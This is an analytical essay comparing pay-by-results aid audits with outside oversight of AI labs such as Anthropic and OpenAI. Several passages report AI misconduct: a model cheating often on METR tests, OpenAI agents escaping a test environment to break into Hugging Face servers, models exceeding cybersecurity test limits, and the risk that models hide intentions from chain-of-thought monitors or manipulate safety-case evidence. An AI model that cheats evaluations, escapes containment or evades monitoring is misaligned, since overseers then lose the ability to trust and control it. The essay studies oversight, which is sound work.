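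Anthropic's Roadmap sets public but non-binding goals, which makes it close to the small design. A law that blocks a model's release is closer to the big design, but that design requires keeping the same test in use for years, which a regulator would struggle to do. Heavy penalties are easier to justify for violations that are hard to dispute, such as lying to an evaluator, than for crossing a threshold that experts interpret differently.

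Clist and Dercon also suggest competitions. A contest between NGOs to increase the use of bed nets, for example, would publicise the winner's methods. Anthropic has made a promise that could have a similar effect. According to Williams and Freund, the company will make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they are more effective and cost about the same. This promise is in force, but it requires strong evidence about the competitor's safeguards, which labs often keep secret.

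### A second measure that earns nothing

Clist and Dercon advise donors to be cautious about any success that appears only in the rewarded measure. A scheme that pays for lower teacher absence, for instance, should also check whether pupils learn more. The household surveys that exposed Gavi's inflated vaccination counts are the best example. They were useful partly because families gained nothing by exaggerating, so a donor that tied payments to the survey results might make them unreliable too. A second measure also costs money and has its own errors.

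The closest equivalent in AI is a model's chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Developers can read it for signs of cheating or deception. But training a model to keep bad intentions out of its reasoning might teach it to hide them instead of abandoning them. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) therefore welcomed the company's decision not to train against the chain of thought.

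That evaluation also showed that a score can mean little by itself. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if METR counted it as success. METR considered neither figure a robust measurement.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was so visible, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. Evaluators need deep access to the company's internal systems to settle this, because ordinary tests before release can't.

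The chain of thought may also become less informative even if nobody trains against it. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, warn in their open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the most advanced models are becoming harder to monitor. They want companies to reject developments that would make monitoring even harder. A lab could therefore have to give up a more capable or efficient design to keep this second measure.

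### What random audits cost and catch

*Using supervised learning to select audit targets in performance-based financing in health* (Grover, Bauhoff and Friedman, 2019) describes how health schemes that pay by results typically check clinics. District supervisors visit every clinic each month or quarter to confirm its figures, and a separate quarterly visit assesses quality. An independent organisation then rechecks a sample of clinics, often chosen at random, and may also trace patients to ask whether they received the recorded care.

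In Burundi, the independent checkers randomly choose one district in each of four provinces every three months. They audit each district's hospital and a random quarter of its health centres. A clinic whose figures are wrong by more than 5 per cent should pay a fine, and one whose figures are wrong by 10 to 20 per cent loses a tenth of its bonus.

| Scheme | Cost of checks |
|---|---|
| Burundi, 2011 | 1 per cent of overall spending |
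| Zambia, 2012–14 | 1.5 per cent of a $15 million pilot, for one round of external checks |
| Argentina | Perhaps 10 per cent of the maximum bonus |
| Benin, 2013–14 | About 30 cents for every dollar of bonuses |

These figures aren't strictly comparable, because some are shares of total spending and others are shares of bonuses. The figures for Burundi and Benin also leave out the time of clinic and district staff. In Zambia, the routine internal checks cost more than the external one.

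Grover and colleagues compared reports with records at 140 Zambian clinics. They counted a clinic as over-reporting if its figures would have earned it a bonus at least 10 per cent higher than its records justified. Between 15 and 23 per cent of clinics over-reported in any one quarter. Some of this may have been honest error. *Factors associated with overreporting based on community verification results* points out that over-reporting can result from poor bookkeeping as well as invention.

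A random visit in the second quarter would have had a 15 per cent chance of finding over-reporting. Of the clinics that over-reported in the first quarter, 58 per cent did so again in the second, so auditors can find more false figures by returning to those clinics. But if auditors visit only earlier offenders, other clinics have little reason to be honest. Visits split evenly between the two groups found over-reporting about 35 per cent of the time.

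The study's main claim is that a machine-learning model could do much better, with an accuracy of 77 to 89 per cent. That is less impressive than it looks, because anyone who assumed that every clinic was honest would have been correct for 81 per cent of them in the first quarter. The paper also lists the verified figures among the model's inputs, and auditors wouldn't have those until after their visit. Grover and colleagues estimate that the model would cut the net cost of checking a clinic from $2,039 to $728, but the entire saving comes from collecting more fines.

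Audits can deter false reports even at clinics that nobody visits, if the penalty is large enough. Suppose a clinic can gain $100 by reporting vaccinations it never gave, and has a 10 per cent chance of an audit that would certainly catch it. If the auditors take back the $100, the fine must exceed $900 for cheating to lose money on average.

Like Gavi's auditors, checkers who look only at records can't tell whether a patient was ever treated. In a Zimbabwean circumcision programme, 94 per cent of the records checked were sufficiently complete, but interviewers reached only 55 per cent of the patients they tried to trace, according to *A results to action framework for community verification*. The other patients may have moved or given a wrong address, so clinics didn't necessarily invent them, but almost half of the sample remains unconfirmed.

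Donors may also cut back on checks that seem to find nothing. *Results-based financing as a strategic purchasing intervention* reports that a Zimbabwean health scheme ended a university's external checks in late 2017 to save money. District nurses took over, though many lacked the vehicles or fuel to visit clinics as often as planned. There was no evidence of significant gaming, so the saving may have been sensible, but weaker checks would make any later gaming harder to notice.

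### Who audits AI labs?

Labs now have several forms of outside checking, but few are compulsory.

| Arrangement | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Yearly review of whether Anthropic follows its own procedures | In force under Anthropic's voluntary policy |
| External review of Anthropic's Risk Reports | In force under the same policy, but required only in narrow circumstances |
| Employee-like access for independent evaluators | Under way at Anthropic, promised by OpenAI |
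| Audits by independent verification organisations | Proposed in the FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts |
| Government evaluators inside labs | Proposed in the draft SAFE AI Act |
| Reporting serious incidents to the authorities | Required by law in California and the EU |
| Safety cases | Recommended by Anthropic for the whole industry, promised only in limited circumstances |

Each year, a third party assesses whether Anthropic followed the main procedures in its policy, but not whether its decisions were good. This review resembles a check of a clinic's records.

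An external review of a Risk Report goes much further, because the reviewers judge Anthropic's reasoning and say where they disagree. The company has to arrange one only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out so much that readers can't properly assess its conclusions. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint some of the company's directors, can also request a review.

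Anthropic chooses the reviewers, but the trust must approve the choice. The reviewing organisation, the reviewers and their managers can't have a financial interest in the company. The reviewers and their managers also can't have a relative, partner or housemate who works there. Experience in aid gives some support for such rules. In the Girls' Education Challenge, NGOs commissioned the evaluations of their own projects, and Clist, who had read the available ones, found that their quality varied.

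Reviewers see nearly all of the report and can publish their criticism, including criticism of how Anthropic treated them, as long as they don't reveal confidential information. But they can't block a release. They receive the report up to a week after the board does and have 30 days to comment, so Anthropic may have acted on the report before they respond.

METR had weaker rights when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, and could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR says it didn't change its conclusions or tone because of OpenAI's review. But it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

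Williams and Freund object that Anthropic's conditions for an external review are so narrow that the company will be "grading its own homework" in the meantime. Anthropic replies that no well-established organisations do this kind of work, but Williams and Freund think a promise to use such organisations would encourage people to create them. Anthropic still decides for itself whether a model has crossed the threshold, though the consequences of admitting it would now be much less severe than a pause.

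### METR and OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly promised independent evaluators ongoing access similar to what employees have.

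Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

OpenAI said its own investigation found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It said the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out. The company also alleged a pattern of misconduct, Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. It gave no details and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation.

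Korbak says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Wang says the company cited her access to an executive's email. She had that access for recruiting, and says she had asked IT to remove it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. In their letter, the three say that they followed the norms of the time and that OpenAI was still developing its rules during the Hugging Face investigation.

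OpenAI hasn't published the evidence behind its decision, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. Labs have legitimate reasons to control what their staff share, and METR itself accepts that they need to protect technical details. But evaluators rely on employees to explain how a company's systems work, and employees will be less helpful if they think they could lose their jobs over a conversation. The letter asks OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations, which would protect both the company's secrets and its employees.

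Later that month, METR's report *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) described gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents as of 21 July. It did not evaluate changes then in progress. To judge this kind of safeguard, evaluators need access to the company's systems and the people who run them, because public documents and tests of a finished model aren't enough.

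### Judging the whole project

An evaluator can ask whether a project achieved its purpose instead of checking one figure. Evaluators did this for DFID's reproductive health programme in Pakistan and found disappointing results. An earlier mid-term review had been encouraging even though it was also independent, so independence wasn't enough. The later evaluators reached a different conclusion because they compared the programme with places outside it.

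The evaluators of DFID's education payments in Rwanda had no ideal control group, so they used a statistical model to predict how many pupils would have completed school without the payments. They found that the payments had no consistent effect. Clist considers this finding especially strong because the model also predicted very well the data that had not been used to build it.

METR attempted a similarly broad judgement of AI companies in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR asked whether the companies' internal AI agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start running without human knowledge or permission, and concluded that they plausibly did. It used its own tests, public documents and information the companies had shared privately. The AI Safety Index's reviewers also use discretion, but rely mostly on what companies disclose.

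METR had no equivalent of Pakistan's control areas, so its conclusion depends more on expert judgement. The work also needs steady funding. When it announced its plan for regular risk assessments, METR (2025) said that each of its main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026.

### Safety cases and incident reports

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer has to explain why the system is safe, not just show that it scored below a threshold. In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic asks for a "strong argument", which is much the same thing, though it doesn't use the term "safety case".

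For example, a developer might argue that its AI agents won't sabotage the company's work in a way that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. While models are weak, it may be enough to show that they couldn't do this unnoticed. For stronger models, Anthropic suggests combining that evidence with limits on what the models can access, monitoring of their actions, and evidence that they have no tendency to deceive.

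Several safeguards together can give less protection than they seem to. Suppose sabotage succeeds only if three safeguards all fail, and each has a 10 per cent chance of failing. The chance of sabotage succeeding is one in 1,000 if the failures are unrelated, but one in ten if the same weakness would defeat all three. A reviewer therefore has to examine how the safeguards depend on each other as well as how strong each one is.

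This flexibility makes a safety case harder to game with a single narrow score, but it also lets a developer select the evidence that suits it. Anthropic acknowledges that companies may disagree widely about what counts as a good argument, and thinks third parties should ultimately decide. It also warns that advanced models may do much of the research behind a safety case and could manipulate the evidence. Anthropic's old threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work required a similar argument, called an "affirmative case", but version 3.0 dropped both the threshold and the requirement.

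Incident reports can reveal mistakes in a safety case because they describe what happened, while a safety case describes what the developer expects. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had gone beyond the intended limits of outside cybersecurity tests and reached the public internet. The models had fewer safeguards than in ordinary use.

However, the number of incidents would make a poor target. A lab that starts monitoring its agents more closely will probably report more incidents even if its models behave no worse, and a lab that lost money for each report would have a reason to monitor them less closely. Regulators can avoid this by penalising labs for concealing incidents rather than for reporting them.

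### Changing a measure without hiding the change

Adaptive management means changing a project's plan, and sometimes its targets, as staff learn what works. DFID did some of this in 2014, when it let Girls' Education Challenge projects stop basing payment on attendance because of measurement problems. But contracts that tie payment to results generally make such changes harder, so Clist suggests that a donor may need to know more at the start than for an ordinary project. That undermines one of the main attractions of Cash on Delivery.

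AI labs need this flexibility even more than aid projects do, because their tests go out of date quickly. Anthropic says it will try not to make its Roadmap goals less ambitious just because it can't meet them. Its Risk Reports must discuss missed goals and changes to the Roadmap, and its board must approve changes to the policy itself. These rules, which are already in force, make it easier to see that a standard has changed, but not to judge whether the change was justified.

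A lab could provide better evidence by running both the old and new tests on the same model before it switches. This would take one extra round of testing and would show whether a model that passes the new test fails the old one. DFID could have done something similar in Rwanda by asking a sample of teachers to take both English tests.
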